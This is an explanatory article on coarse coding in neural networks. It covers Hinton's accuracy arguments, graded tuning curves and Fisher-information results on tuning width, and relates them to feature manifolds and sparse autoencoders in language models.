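# Coarse coding: how many broadly tuned detectors encode a continuous quantity, and what this implies about neural network features

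## What is coarse coding, and which two descriptions does it bring together?

Coarse coding is a way for a network of simple computing elements to represent a quantity such as a position, an angle or a count. Each element responds to a broad range of values, and the ranges overlap, so the combination of active elements specifies the value more closely than a single element can. Researchers in cognitive science and artificial intelligence analysed the scheme in the 1980s to learn how a network, or a brain, could encode position and orientation accurately without a separate element for every position and orientation it could distinguish. Researchers have since found much the same pattern inside large language models. This raises a question about how to describe such a network, because one can treat it either as a set of detectors, each of which signals that some property is present, or as the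 carrier of one continuous variable.

Connectionists worked out the coarse coding scheme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* defines connectionism as a movement in cognitive science that aims to explain human intellectual abilities with artificial neural networks. One influential group formed at the University of California, San Diego, in January 1982, when the cognitive psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland, together with Geoffrey Hinton, started a discussion group with colleagues. The group's work led to the two volumes of *Parallel Distributed Processing* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986). The third chapter, *Distributed Representations*, by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, is the standard account of coarse coding.

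Much of that account dates from 1981, when Hinton, in *Shape Representation in Parallel Systems*, considered how a network could recognise shapes. A piece of an object can vary in seven ways relative to a frame of reference (three for position, three for orientation, one for size). With a hundred distinguishable values for each, there are 10<sup>14</sup> possibilities, too many for each to have its own element. Hinton proposed coarse coding to solve this problem. Rumelhart and McClelland also credited David Willshaw's mathematical work on distributed memories as a source of the idea. By 1985 it had reached the computer science department at Rochester, where Sullins, in *Value Cell Encoding Strategies*, treated it as one way to store values of several variables in fewer cells.

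### Twelve units on a line

The computing elements are called *units*. Each unit has an *activity*, a number that in the simplest models is either 0 (off) or 1 (on) and in others can take many values in between. Connections run from unit to unit, and each has a *weight*, a number that sets how strongly one unit's activity affects the other. A positive weight excites the receiving unit and a negative one inhibits it. Typically a unit multiplies each incoming activity by the weight of its connection, adds up the products, and sets its new activity according to the sum, for instance by turning on when the sum passes a threshold. No central controller directs the units. In Rumelhart and McClelland's framework, the network's knowledge is stored in its weights, and the pattern of activity over its units is what it represents at that moment.

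Suppose twelve on/off units respond to the position of a point on a line marked from 0 to 140. Unit 1 is on when the point lies between 0 and 30, unit 2 when it lies between 10 and 40, unit 3 between 20 and 50, and so on in steps of ten up to unit 12, which covers 110 to 140. The range a unit responds to is its *receptive field*. Here every field is 30 wide and overlaps its neighbours.

If the point is at 47, units 3, 4 and 5 come on and the other nine stay off. From unit 4 alone, we could tell only that the point is between 30 and 60. But the fields of units 3, 4 and 5 all overlap only between 40 and 50, so the three together narrow the point's location to that range. If the point moves to 52, unit 3 goes off, unit 6 comes on, and the shared range becomes 50 to 60.

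Graded units can provide more information than on/off units. A *tuning curve* is a plot of a unit's activity against the value of the encoded quantity. Suppose every unit has the same tent-shaped curve, with an activity of 1 at the centre of its field that falls in a straight line to 0 at both edges. With the point at 47, units 3, 4 and 5 have activities of 0.20, 0.87 and 0.47. At 49, their activities are 0.07, 0.73 and 0.60. On/off units would respond identically at 47 and 49, because the same three are active at both, but the graded activities differ. How finely graded units can distinguish values depends on how precise their activities are allowed to be. Hinton and colleagues warned against allowing unlimited precision, since one unit could then hold an infinite amount of information.

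The line example shows how overlapping fields combine, but not that wide fields are better than narrow ones. Twelve on/off units with narrow fields laid end to end, each a little under 12 wide, would locate the point almost as well. Hinton states in *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding* that coarse coding does not help in one dimension. Wide fields help when the encoded quantity varies along two or more dimensions, such as the position of a dot on a plane. Accuracy then grows with the size of the fields as well as with the number of units.

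### Local and distributed representation

Those twelve narrow units laid end to end would be a *local representation*, which has one unit for each thing represented. A well-known caricature of this idea in neuroscience is the "grandmother cell", a neuron that fires only for one's grandmother. According to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), the term began as a joke, and the neuron that became famous for responding to pictures of Jennifer Aniston also responded to her co-star Lisa Kudrow. Local representations are still easy to understand and to wire by hand, because the structure of the network matches the structure of the knowledge it represents.

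In a *distributed representation*, each thing is represented by a pattern over many units, and each unit helps represent many things. With the overlapping fields on the line, position 47 is represented by a pattern over units 3, 4 and 5, and unit 4 is part of the pattern for every position from 30 to 60. Coarse coding is therefore a distributed representation in which the units have wide, overlapping receptive fields and the combination of active units determines the value.

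Hinton also told his students that every unit must represent something, so every representation is local on its own terms. "Distributed" describes a many-to-many relation between two sets of things, much as "moving" describes an object relative to something else. His remark already allows both descriptions of the network, since unit 4 is a local representation of the property "between 30 and 60" and, relative to exact positions, one part of a distributed code.

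### Vectors, directions, manifolds and sparse autoencoders

Recent work on language models uses a more geometrical vocabulary, which the same twelve units can illustrate. The point at 47 produces the activities (0, 0, 0.20, 0.87, 0.47, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), listed in unit order. This list is called the *activation vector*, and it gives the coordinates of a point in a twelve-dimensional space with one axis for each unit. A layer of a large language model has thousands of units, so its activation space has thousands of dimensions, one for each unit.

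A *direction* in that space is a fixed set of proportions among the units. "Unit 4 alone" is a direction, and so is "units 3 and 4 equally, with unit 9 going down as they go up". How far an activation vector extends along a direction is a weighted sum of its activities. Units already compute weighted sums of their inputs, so later units can easily pick up whatever a direction encodes. Many researchers think that language models encode concepts as directions, with each activation vector a sum of the vectors for the concepts in play. This is the linear representation hypothesis. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) gives a well-known example from 2024. Researchers found a component of a model's vectors that encoded the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they strengthened it, the model kept bringing up the bridge.

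A *representation manifold* is the curve or surface that activation vectors trace as the encoded quantity varies. As the point moves along the line from 0 to 140, the activation vector traces a curve through the twelve-dimensional space, and one number specifies its position on that curve. The curve bends constantly because the activation of one unit after another rises and falls, and the vectors for 47 and 107 have no active unit in common. The curve therefore doesn't lie along any single direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) admit that the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope". They observe curved structures of few dimensions on which activation vectors appear to lie, but whether these meet the strict geometric definition is still open.

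The units in a trained model have no labels, and single units often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for components that are easier to interpret. A common tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to reconstruct the first network's activation vectors from a small number of parts. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual form. An encoder turns the activation vector x into a much longer list of feature activities, f = σ(Wx + b), where σ is a function such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. A decoder then computes a reconstruction, x̂ = Df + c. Each column of D is a direction in the original space, and the columns together make up the learned dictionary. Training reduces ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f), where the first term measures reconstruction error, S(f) penalises having many active features, and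 λ sets the strength of that penalty.

If the activation vectors lie along a curve, the features may divide it up, each active on one stretch. This is called *tiling*, and *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) found in simulations that it can slightly lower the training loss. Such features behave much like the twelve units. Bhalla and colleagues call them localised detectors with receptive fields on the manifold, and plot their tuning curves.

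### What "feature" meant then and now

The word "feature" can confuse a reader who moves between the 1986 chapter and current papers. Hinton and colleagues used it for the thing that a network encodes, such as a dot, a corner or an edge at a particular place and angle. In their sense, the point at 47 is a feature, and units 3, 4 and 5 jointly encode it. They used "microfeature" for what a single active unit stands for. They were not strict about this distinction, since an earlier chapter in the same book, by the same three authors, describes the units of a distributed representation as standing for "small, feature-like entities".

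In interpretability research today, a feature is something inside the network. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes four current uses: a single unit, a direction in activation space, an element of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, and a node in a circuit (a part of the network that researchers have identified as producing some behaviour). The dictionary element is the dominant use. In the modern sense, unit 4 could be a feature, and 47 is one of the values it responds to. So the 1986 statement that each feature activates many units and the modern observation that one value activates several features can describe the same arrangement. It helps to call a feature in the 1986 sense an *encoded item* and to keep "feature" for the detector or direction.

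### The two descriptions

In the earlier example with on/off units, the point is at 47. A *discrete-property description* treats each detector as a property that is either present or absent. Unit 3 is on, so the point lies between 20 and 50; unit 4 is on, so it lies between 30 and 60; unit 5 is on, so it lies between 40 and 70; and the other nine properties are absent. These are twelve separate facts, and the number 47 is not among them. When the point moves to 52, one property disappears and another appears.

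A *continuous-variable description* of the same activity has a single entry, the position these units encode, which is now somewhere in the forties (47 if the units are graded). Positions have an order and distances between them, so 47 is nearer to 52 than to 107. When the point moves to 52, the position goes up by 5. This description leaves out how many units there are and where their fields begin and end.

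Researchers use both descriptions for real networks. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks its place in a line of text. They describe this tracking both in terms of a family of discrete features and in terms of a one-dimensional manifold, and call the two accounts "dual interpretations".

"Dual" could mean either of two things. The first is that the descriptions are rivals, and at most one is right about a given network. One person might then hold that the network contains only a set of detectors, and that the single quantity is an observer's summary of them. Another might hold that the network contains a curve, and that the "detectors" are pieces a researcher's method has cut it into.

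The two descriptions may instead apply at different levels and both be true, because the detectors and their particular fields make it true that the network encodes a position. In what philosophers call *realisation*, a lower-level arrangement makes a higher-level description true, though other arrangements could also have done so. Thirty units with different fields could encode the same position, and so could one unit whose activity rose in proportion to it. Hinton and colleagues similarly presented distributed representations in general as a way of implementing more abstract schemes. Connectionists and their critics went on to argue about what it means to speak of levels in this way.

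The levels answer looks easy for the twelve units because their receptive fields were defined along a line given from the start. Nobody specified such a line for a trained language model. Here too, the learned features and the manifold both describe activation vectors, so the units are at a lower level than either. We have to study such a network to find out whether its features realise the continuous variable, because the definition of coarse coding doesn't settle this.

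## How can many broadly tuned units give a precise value?

On a line, wide overlapping fields do little better than narrow ones laid end to end. Their advantage begins in two dimensions. Hinton and colleagues asked how many units a network needs to encode the position of a single dot in a plane to a given accuracy. They measured accuracy by counting the different patterns of activity the dot would produce as it moved a standard distance, so a code that goes through 400 patterns is twice as accurate as one that goes through 200. They considered only on/off units and ignored how activity changes over time. To put numbers on their argument, suppose the plane is a square with sides of length 1 and the network has 1,000 units.

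### Separate units for each coordinate

A simple arrangement splits the units into an X group and a Y group of 500 each. Each X unit covers a narrow vertical strip and each Y unit a narrow horizontal one, so a dot turns on one unit in each group. As the dot crosses the square from left to right, the 500 X units come on in turn. The accuracy is therefore 500, and the network can distinguish 500 × 500 = 250,000 positions.

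The arrangement fails when there are two dots. Dots at (0.2, 0.3) and (0.8, 0.7) turn on the X units for 0.2 and 0.8 and the Y units for 0.3 and 0.7. Dots at (0.2, 0.7) and (0.8, 0.3) turn on the same units, so the pattern doesn't show which x goes with which y. This is the *binding problem*, and it gets worse quickly as dots are added. Sullins points out that m points in k dimensions yield m<sup>k</sup> possible combinations of coordinates, of which only m are real. Three dots in a plane produce six false positions, and ten produce ninety.

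Separate X and Y units can limit what a later unit computes even when there is only one dot. Suppose the later unit should turn on for a dot at (0.2, 0.3) or (0.8, 0.7), but not for one at (0.2, 0.7) or (0.8, 0.3). Let a and b be the weights from the X units for 0.2 and 0.8, c and d the weights from the Y units for 0.3 and 0.7, and t the threshold. The unit must turn on in the first two cases, so a + c and b + d must each exceed t, and the sum of all four weights must exceed 2t. It must stay off in the other two, so a + d and b + c can each be at most t. The same sum can then be at most 2t, so no choice of weights and threshold works for all four cases.

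A conventional computer avoids the problem by keeping each dot's coordinates in a separate record. A network of units has no records, and Hinton described two substitutes in his 1981 paper. One is simultaneity, in which the network represents one object at a time and the units for its shape and size are active together. The shape then has the same pattern at every size, so whatever the network has learned about circles, such as their name, applies to circles of any size. But if a large circle and a small square are both present, the units for "large", "small", "circle" and "square" are all active, and the pattern doesn't show which size belongs to which shape.

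Hinton's other substitute is a unit for each combination. His example is a model of word recognition by Rumelhart and McClelland, which has a separate unit for every letter in every position. The H in FISH and the H in CHIP turn on different units, so the network can represent several letters at once, and each H can support its own word. This requires a great many units, and the code no longer reflects what the two H's have in common.

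### One unit for each small zone

Giving each combination of coordinates its own unit means dividing the square into small zones that don't overlap, with one unit per zone. With 1,000 units, the zones form a grid of about 32 by 32. Each active unit fixes both coordinates, so two dots cause no confusion. But a dot crossing the square passes through only 32 zones, whereas the X group went through 500 patterns. In general, n units covering k dimensions can distinguish about n^(1/k) values along each dimension. Doubling this accuracy takes four times as many units in a plane and 64 times as many in six dimensions, where 1,000 units distinguish only about three values per dimension.

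Hinton and colleagues traced this waste to how rarely each unit is on. A unit that is on with probability p conveys an average of −p log<sub>2</sub> p − (1 − p) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − p) bits, which is one bit if the unit is on half the time. In the grid, with one dot that could be anywhere, p is 0.001 and each unit conveys about 0.011 bits. The grid would be a reasonable choice if dots filled a large part of the space, since many units would be on. With only a dot or two, it would be more efficient to have each unit on more often, which requires bigger zones.

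### Large, overlapping zones

Each unit now responds to a circular zone of radius r, with the centres scattered at random over the square. The zones overlap, so the dot turns on many units. As the dot moves in a straight line from the left side of the square to the right, the pattern of activity changes only when the dot enters or leaves a zone. We can therefore find the accuracy by counting the zone boundaries that the line crosses.

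The line cuts through a zone if the zone's centre is no more than r above or below the line. All such centres lie in a strip of length 1 and width 2r. The strip has an area of 2r, so on average it contains 2nr of the n centres. The dot enters each of these zones once and leaves it once, so the pattern changes about 4nr times.

With 1,000 zones of radius 0.1, that makes 4 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 400 changes, ignoring effects at the edges of the square, compared with 32 for the grid. Each circular zone is 0.2 across, about six times the width of a grid cell, yet together the zones locate the dot to within about 0.0025 on average, compared with 0.032 for the grid. The circles cross one another at about 126,000 points in the square and divide it into roughly that many regions, nearly all with a unique pattern.

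The count would be too high if the dot entered a zone and left it without crossing any other boundary, because the code would then return to an earlier pattern. Hinton and colleagues considered this effect negligible as long as the zones are dense. They are dense here, because an average point lies inside about 31 zones, and the dot typically crosses about sixty boundaries of other zones while passing through one.

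The X and Y groups still do better for a single dot, with 500 patterns against 400 for coarse coding. But coarse coding can show which x goes with which y when there are two dots, because each unit responds to a combination of x and y. Dots at (0.2, 0.3) and (0.8, 0.7) are too far apart for any one zone to contain both, so each turns on its own cluster of about 31 units. The false pair at (0.2, 0.7) and (0.8, 0.3) would turn on completely different clusters. This works only when the dots are far apart compared with the size of the zones.

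Sullins also examined a hybrid, with fine X and Y groups plus a coarse grid of combination units that records roughly which x belongs with which y. With 100 steps along each axis and grid cells ten steps wide, the hybrid needs 200 fine units and 100 grid units, or 300 in total. Coarse coding with zones of that width needs 1,000, and a unit for every fine position needs 10,000. In Sullins's comparison, the hybrid and coarse coding could hold similar numbers of points before errors became likely, though the hybrid could hold up to four times as many.

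### More dimensions, and only one

The same counting works in a space of any number of dimensions k. The zones become spheres or their higher-dimensional counterparts, and the strip around the line becomes a cylinder of radius r. The cylinder's length is fixed, and its cross-section has k − 1 dimensions, so its volume grows as r<sup>k−1</sup>. Therefore

accuracy ∝ n r<sup>k−1</sup>.

Hinton and colleagues applied this to a short edge in three-dimensional space, whose position and orientation take six numbers to specify. Doubling the radius of the zones makes the code 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 times as accurate along any line through this six-dimensional space, with no more units. They called the intuition that larger zones make representations sloppier "entirely wrong". Accuracy also grows in proportion to n, while a grid's accuracy grows only as the kth root of n. With a million units and a radius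 of 0.2 in a six-dimensional space with sides of length 1, a line through the middle crosses about 3,400 boundaries, while a grid of a million cells has only ten cells along each side.

Neurons in the visual cortex that respond to complex patterns often have large receptive fields. Researchers commonly took this as a step towards recognising a pattern wherever it appears, which means discarding its position. Based on the formula, Hinton and colleagues suggested that the large fields might instead help pinpoint where the pattern is. The formula alone can't settle which view is right, because it shows only that a group of such neurons could encode position accurately.

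Hinton had first reached the result in 1981 by a different route, asking when two nearby dots produce different patterns. They do if at least one zone contains one dot but not the other. A zone contains a dot when its centre lies inside a circle of radius r around the dot. The circles around the two dots almost coincide, and a zone distinguishes the dots only if its centre falls in one of the two thin crescents where the circles don't overlap. If the dots are a small distance s apart, each crescent has an area of about 2rs. With s = 0.01 and r = 0.1, the two crescents together have an area of 0.004, so about four of the 1,000 centres fall inside them, and the chance that none does is about 2 per cent. Larger zones have longer crescents, so fewer zones are needed. In k dimensions, the number of units needed for a given accuracy falls as 1/r<sup>k−1</sup>. Hinton noted that the argument is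 hard to turn into a formal proof, because how much larger r must be than s depends on the number of dimensions.

The zones needn't be random, or round. Sullins used square grids, each shifted diagonally by one step from the one before. Suppose the fine positions are whole numbers from 0 to 29 along each axis, which makes 900 in all. Three coarse grids with cells three steps wide have about 100 cells each, so 300 units replace 900. A dot at (7, 5) turns on one cell in each grid:

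| Grid | x covered by the active cell | y covered by the active cell |
|---|---|---|
| Unshifted | 6 to 8 | 3 to 5 |
| Shifted by one step | 5 to 7 | 5 to 7 |
| Shifted by two steps | 7 to 9 | 4 to 6 |

Only x = 7 and y = 5 appear in all three rows. Sullins recovers the position by adding one to a tally for each fine position that an active coarse cell covers. Only the true position reaches three. In k dimensions, zones D steps wide reduce the number of units by a factor of D<sup>k−1</sup>. For the seven-dimensional shapes that led Hinton to the scheme, zones ten steps wide would reduce the number of units from 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>8</sup>.

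In his lecture, Hinton explained the gain in terms of surface, meaning the boundary between the points that activate an on/off unit and those that don't. A code needs a lot of boundary to make many fine distinctions. The 1,000 circles of radius 0.1 have a total circumference of about 628. Matching that total with circles of radius 0.01 would take 10,000 of them.

In one dimension there is no such gain, because a zone is a stretch of the line and has two end points however long it is. In the formula, r<sup>k−1</sup> is 1 when k is 1. The twelve units on the line from 0 to 140 are an example. Their fields were 30 wide and began at intervals of ten, so most end points coincided with another unit's starting point, and the code changed only every ten steps. With fields 25 wide, the end points fall halfway between starting points, and the code changes every five steps along most of the line. With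 fields 45 wide, it still changes every five steps in the middle. Overlap can nearly double the number of patterns that twelve on/off units produce on a line, compared with fields laid end to end, but extra width beyond that adds no more.

### What graded activity adds

Graded units can do much better than one pattern every five steps. With the same tent-shaped tuning curves, 30 wide at the base, a point at 47 gives unit 4, centred at 45, an activity of 0.87. A point at 43 would give it the same activity. Unit 5, centred at 55, has an activity of 0.47, which fits either 47 or 63. Only 47 fits both activities. Subtracting unit 4's activity from unit 5's, multiplying by 7.5 and adding 50 gives the position of any point between the two centres. Equal activities give 50, the midpoint, and unequal ones shift the answer towards the more active unit.

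Walters (1987), in *Properties of Connectionist Variable Representations*, showed that two overlapping units are enough to give a precise value even when the curves are not tent-shaped and the centres are unevenly spaced, provided each curve rises steadily to a single peak and then falls steadily, and at least two units respond to every value. The method slides a mirror image of the tuning curve along the units' activities until it fits best. Picking the most active unit is much quicker, but it can give only as many different answers as there are units.

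Two units also help when something besides the encoded quantity affects their activity. Walters gave the example of units that detect edges in an image and respond more strongly when the edge has the right orientation or higher contrast. From one such unit's activity, we can't tell a low-contrast edge at the best orientation from a high-contrast edge slightly off it. We can tell them apart using two overlapping units if contrast multiplies both activities by the same factor, because the factor cancels in their ratio. In the line example, unit 5's activity divided by unit 4's is 7/13 when the point is at 47, and it stays 7/13 if both activities halve.

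With unlimited precision, one unit could hold both coordinates of a dot, for instance by alternating their digits, so that 0.47 and 0.52 become 0.4572. Hinton and colleagues ruled this out and suggested a more realistic assumption in a footnote. A unit could send discrete impulses with a probability that depends on its activity, which they thought came close to the precision of real neural circuits. Suppose a unit has a hundred chances to send an impulse and takes each with probability 0.5. The fraction it sends will typically be off by about 0.05. On the slope of a tent that falls from 1 to 0 over 15 steps, that is an error of 0.75 steps in the position.

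Walters found that the size of this error depends on the slope of the tuning curve. Where the curve is steep, a small change in the value changes the activity a lot, so a given error in the activity causes only a small error in the estimated value. The same error in activity causes a much larger one where the curve is flat, as at a flat peak. Walters therefore advised against bell-shaped curves, which are flat at the top, for units that must give their best estimates near their peak. In a population, a neighbouring unit can make up for the flat top, because the peak of one unit's curve lies on the slope of the next. It is harder to determine how wide the curves should be when there is noise.

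### Colour vision as a precursor

The idea of identifying a value from a few broad detectors is much older than connectionism. In an 1801 lecture to the Royal Society, the physicist Thomas Young argued that the eye could not have a separate kind of nerve fibre for every colour of the spectrum, and proposed three kinds. The physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz revived the theory half a century later. In *On the Recent Advances in the Theory of Vision* (translation published 1872), he recalled having "wasted a long time in unavailing efforts" on colour before discovering that Young had already solved the problem. *Vectorial principles of sensorimotor decoding* (2025) traces the theory forward to the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, who treated colours as points in a vector space with the three kinds of receptor as its basis.

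Each kind of receptor responds to a broad band of wavelengths, and the bands overlap. A single receptor can't distinguish a dim light at its best wavelength from a bright light some way off it, just as the edge detector can't separate contrast from orientation. The proportions among the activities of the three kinds resolve this ambiguity and let people distinguish far more than three colours. The eye can locate a single wavelength quite accurately, but with only three kinds of receptor it can't tell a mixture of two wavelengths from a single one in between. For example, a suitable mixture of red and green light excites the receptors in the same proportions as pure yellow light does, so the two look alike.

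### One unit whose activity is the value

A network could also represent a position on a line with a single unit whose activity is proportional to the position. The point at 47 on the line of length 140 would give it an activity of 47/140, or 0.34. In *Cortical connections and parallel processing* (1986), Dana Ballard called this *variable* coding and compared it with *value* coding, in which each value has its own unit. Physiologists already called the first a frequency code, because the neuron's firing rate carries the value, and the second a labelled line, because the value depends only on which neuron is firing.

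Walters compared how many units each code needs and how much each unit must store. To distinguish 256 values, a variable unit needs 256 activity levels, which take 8 bits of storage. Value units need only one bit each, but the code requires 256 of them. Overlapping graded units fall between these extremes, with several distinguishable levels per unit and a moderate number of units. Walters placed many neurons in the visual system in this middle class. Neurons in the primary visual cortex that respond to a small range of edge orientations also respond to a small range of edge widths, so they encode combinations of the two. In area MT, which processes motion, one set of neurons responds to speed and another to direction, much like separate X and Y groups.

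A single variable unit can encode the position, but its activity must be very precise. An error of 0.05 puts the position off by 7, because the whole range of 140 has to fit between 0 and 1. Averaging twelve such units would reduce the typical error to about 2 if their errors were independent. With the twelve tent-shaped units, the same error in one activity puts the position off by only 0.75, because each unit's activity goes through its full range over a short stretch of the line. However, a variable unit needs no decoding, and its activity directly preserves order and distance.

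A variable unit also represents only one value at a time. If there are points at 30 and 110, a single activity can't represent both, and a value halfway between them would be wrong for each. Walters notes that a variable code needs a separate copy for every value present, while one set of value units can represent several at once. This matters for vision, where many edges appear together. It also suited Ballard's view that the brain must do a great many things in parallel. He observed that neurons are only about a hundred times faster than the quickest complex behaviour, which leaves time for perhaps a hundred steps in a row.

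Terrence Sejnowski took a similar view of the cortex in the second volume of *Parallel Distributed Processing*. Because cortical neurons are usually broadly tuned along several dimensions, he argued that a single neuron's firing rate represents the probability that the variables lie within some region, not the value of a variable. On this reading, a graded unit still detects a property, that the value is in the unit's region, and its activity expresses how likely that is. Only the activity of many units together represents the value, whereas a variable unit represents it with its activity alone.

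## When does broad tuning improve precision, and when does it harm it?

The dot in the square was easy to locate partly because there was at most one other dot, far away, and partly because each unit was on if and only if a dot lay in its zone. Hinton and colleagues discussed what happens when dots crowd together. Theoretical neuroscientists later studied noisy units and found that broad tuning can improve precision, leave it unchanged or reduce it, depending largely on how many dimensions the encoded quantity has.

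### Crowded items

Suppose two dots lie 0.05 apart among the 1,000 circular zones of radius 0.1, and a third dot is added midway between them. An on/off unit responds identically whether its zone holds one dot or several, so the third dot changes the pattern only if it turns on a unit that the other two left off. The centre of that unit's zone would have to lie in one of two slivers with a combined area of about 0.00008. With 1,000 randomly placed centres, both slivers are empty more than nine times in ten, so the two dots and the three dots usually produce the same pattern. The grid of small zones locates a single dot much less accurately, but any two dots more than 0.032 apart along either axis turn on different units.

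Hinton and colleagues described this as a trade-off between resolution and accuracy. Resolution is how close together two values can be and still be distinguished. Their rule of thumb was to make the fields about as wide as the spacing between items present at the same time. For dots about 0.05 apart, that means zones of radius 0.025. The pattern then changes about 100 times as a dot crosses the square, down from 400 but still three times the grid's 32. Even this count overstates the accuracy, because a typical point now lies in only two zones and one point in seven lies in none. Units that count the dots in their zones could handle a few nearby dots, but not many.

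The total number of dots matters too. With one dot, about 3 per cent of the 1,000 large zones are active. With 22 randomly placed dots, about half are active, which is ideal. With 100 dots, about 96 per cent are active, so few units can help distinguish one arrangement from another. The grid would have only a tenth of its units on for the same 100 dots. Hinton and colleagues concluded that coarse coding can only make things worse if items are so dense that even a local code would have its units on half the time.

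Hinton and colleagues also noticed that coarseness tends to grow when coarse codes interact. Each field in the line example is 30 wide. If each second-layer unit turns on when any of three neighbouring first-layer units is on, a unit that receives input from units 3, 4 and 5 responds from 20 to 70. A third layer built in the same way has fields 70 wide. They thought a network would probably need *lateral inhibition*, in which active units reduce the activity of their neighbours, to counteract this, but they left the matter for further research. *Transmission of Population-Coded Information*, a later study of noisy layers, describes drawbacks to both wide tuning and sharpening. Wide tuning smears the input but raises overall activity. Sharpening can improve accuracy, but it lowers activity and makes the units' random fluctuations depend on one another.

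### Fisher information

Counting code changes ignores noise. Real neurons fire a varying number of impulses even when the same stimulus recurs, so a small change in the pattern may be due to chance. Theorists therefore usually measure accuracy with *Fisher information*, which is high when a small change in the encoded value sharply changes the probabilities of the possible activities. The activities then locate the value well. Under the Cramér–Rao bound, an estimate that is right on average has a mean squared error of at least one divided by the Fisher information.

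If a unit's noise is the same size everywhere, its Fisher information is the slope of its tuning curve divided by the typical size of the noise, all squared. A tent-shaped unit on the line with typical noise of 0.05 in its activity has Fisher information (1/15 ÷ 0.05)<sup>2</sup> = 1.78. The smallest typical error in the estimated position is then 1/√1.78, the same 0.75 steps as before. When the noise in different units is independent, their Fisher information adds up. Three units respond to most points on the line, so the total there is 5.33 and the smallest typical error is 0.43 steps.

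Computing the Fisher information requires describing the network both as a code for a continuous variable and as a set of individual detectors. Fisher information concerns arbitrarily small changes in the variable, and its size depends on the detectors' tuning curves and noise.

### The effect of dimension

On a line, widening the tents while keeping their height the same reduces precision. If they become twice as wide, a typical point activates six units instead of three, but each slope is half as steep, so each unit contributes only a quarter as much information. Total information falls from 5.33 to 2.67, and the smallest typical error rises from 0.43 to 0.61 steps.

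With more dimensions, the number of responding units grows faster. Let w be the width of the tuning curves, k the number of dimensions and n the number of units, with centres spread evenly over the space. A unit responds to a point if its centre lies within a distance proportional to w, so the number of responding units grows as n w<sup>k</sup>. Each one's slope falls as 1/w, and its Fisher information as 1/w<sup>2</sup>. Multiplying the two gives

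Fisher information ∝ n w<sup>k−2</sup>.

Zhang and Sejnowski (1999), in *Neuronal Tuning*, derived this rule and showed that it doesn't depend on the exact shape of the tuning curves or on the probability distribution of the impulses. It also allows for some correlated noise. When every tuning curve doubles in width, the rule gives the following changes:

| Dimensions | Responding units | Information from each | Total information | Smallest typical error |
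|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 2 | × 1/4 | × 1/2 | × 1.41 |
| 2 | × 4 | × 1/4 | × 1 | × 1 |
| 3 | × 8 | × 1/4 | × 2 | × 0.71 |
| 6 | × 64 | × 1/4 | × 16 | × 0.25 |

Tuning width therefore does not affect precision for the dot in a plane, the main example in the 1986 chapter. For the edge in six dimensions, broad tuning still helps, but doubling the width makes the estimate only four times as accurate, whereas Hinton and colleagues had calculated a factor of 32.

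The difference comes partly from the shape of the tuning curves. An on/off unit has a sharp boundary however large its zone, while a graded curve of fixed height gets flatter as it widens. A unit with a flat top and a sloping rim lies between these cases. Only units whose rim passes over the encoded point contribute information, and their number grows as the surface of the zone, w<sup>k−1</sup>, times the width of the rim. If the rim keeps the same width as the zones grow, the Fisher information also grows as w<sup>k−1</sup>, which is the 1986 exponent. If the rim widens in proportion to the zone, its slope gets flatter, which removes a factor of w and lowers the exponent to k − 2.

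The other reason is that error shrinks at different rates under the two measures. Without noise, doubling the number of code changes divides the line into pieces half as long, so the error halves. With noise, the smallest typical error is proportional to one over the square root of the Fisher information, so doubling the number of units reduces it by only about 30 per cent. The 1986 formula is correct for perfectly reliable on/off units, but it overstates the precision the same scheme could achieve with neurons.

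### Unequal widths

The rule assumes that each unit is equally broad in every dimension. Neurons often respond to several features, such as the position, colour and speed of an object, and may be much more selective for one than for another. Eurich and Wilke (2000), in *Multidimensional Encoding Strategy of Spiking Neurons*, showed that the best way to encode one feature accurately is to have narrow tuning for that feature and broad tuning for all the others. Their conference paper of the previous year, Wilke and Eurich (1999), *What Does a Neuron Talk About?*, gives the formula. The Fisher information about feature i is proportional to

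n (w<sub>1</sub> w<sub>2</sub> … w<sub>k</sub>) / w<sub>i</sub><sup>2</sup>.

Halving the tuning width for feature i doubles the information about i and halves the information about every other feature, regardless of the number of dimensions. Narrow tuning for i makes the tuning curves steep along i, and broad tuning for the other features keeps many units active. The X group, with its narrow vertical strips, is an extreme example.

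A physiologist can also use the formula to compare how accurately a group of neurons encodes different features. The smallest squared errors are proportional to the squared tuning widths, so if the neurons are three times as broadly tuned for size as for position, in comparable units, the smallest squared error for size is nine times as large. The neurons may also respond to features that nobody has measured, but the unknown widths for those features change every error by the same factor, so they don't affect the ratios. Wilke and Eurich suggested using these ratios to form hypotheses about what a group of neurons does. They contrasted this with the idea that extremely narrow tuning gives a detector cell its function, as in the "bug detectors" that earlier researchers had looked for in the visual systems of amphibians.

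Tuning curves can be too narrow to cover the space. If the tents on the line were 5 steps wide with centres 10 steps apart, half the line would activate no unit. In those gaps the Fisher information would be zero and the bound on the error would be infinite. Wilke and Eurich point out that the formula holds only while the tuning curves cover the space evenly.

### Finite ranges and limited firing

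When there is noise, the size of the space affects which tuning width is best. Brown and Bäcker (2006), in *Optimal neuronal tuning for finite stimulus spaces*, repeated Zhang and Sejnowski's analysis for a quantity with a limited range. They found that narrow tuning was better in two dimensions as well as in one, and that in three or more dimensions there was a best width. Hinton and colleagues had thought that the size of the space would rarely matter, because crowding would cause trouble long before the fields became as large as the space.

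When every field covers most of the range, nearly all the units already respond to any given value, so broadening the fields further recruits few additional units and mainly flattens the tuning curves. In two dimensions, the gain from recruiting units and the loss from flatter slopes would otherwise cancel exactly, so any shortfall in recruitment makes broader tuning less precise.

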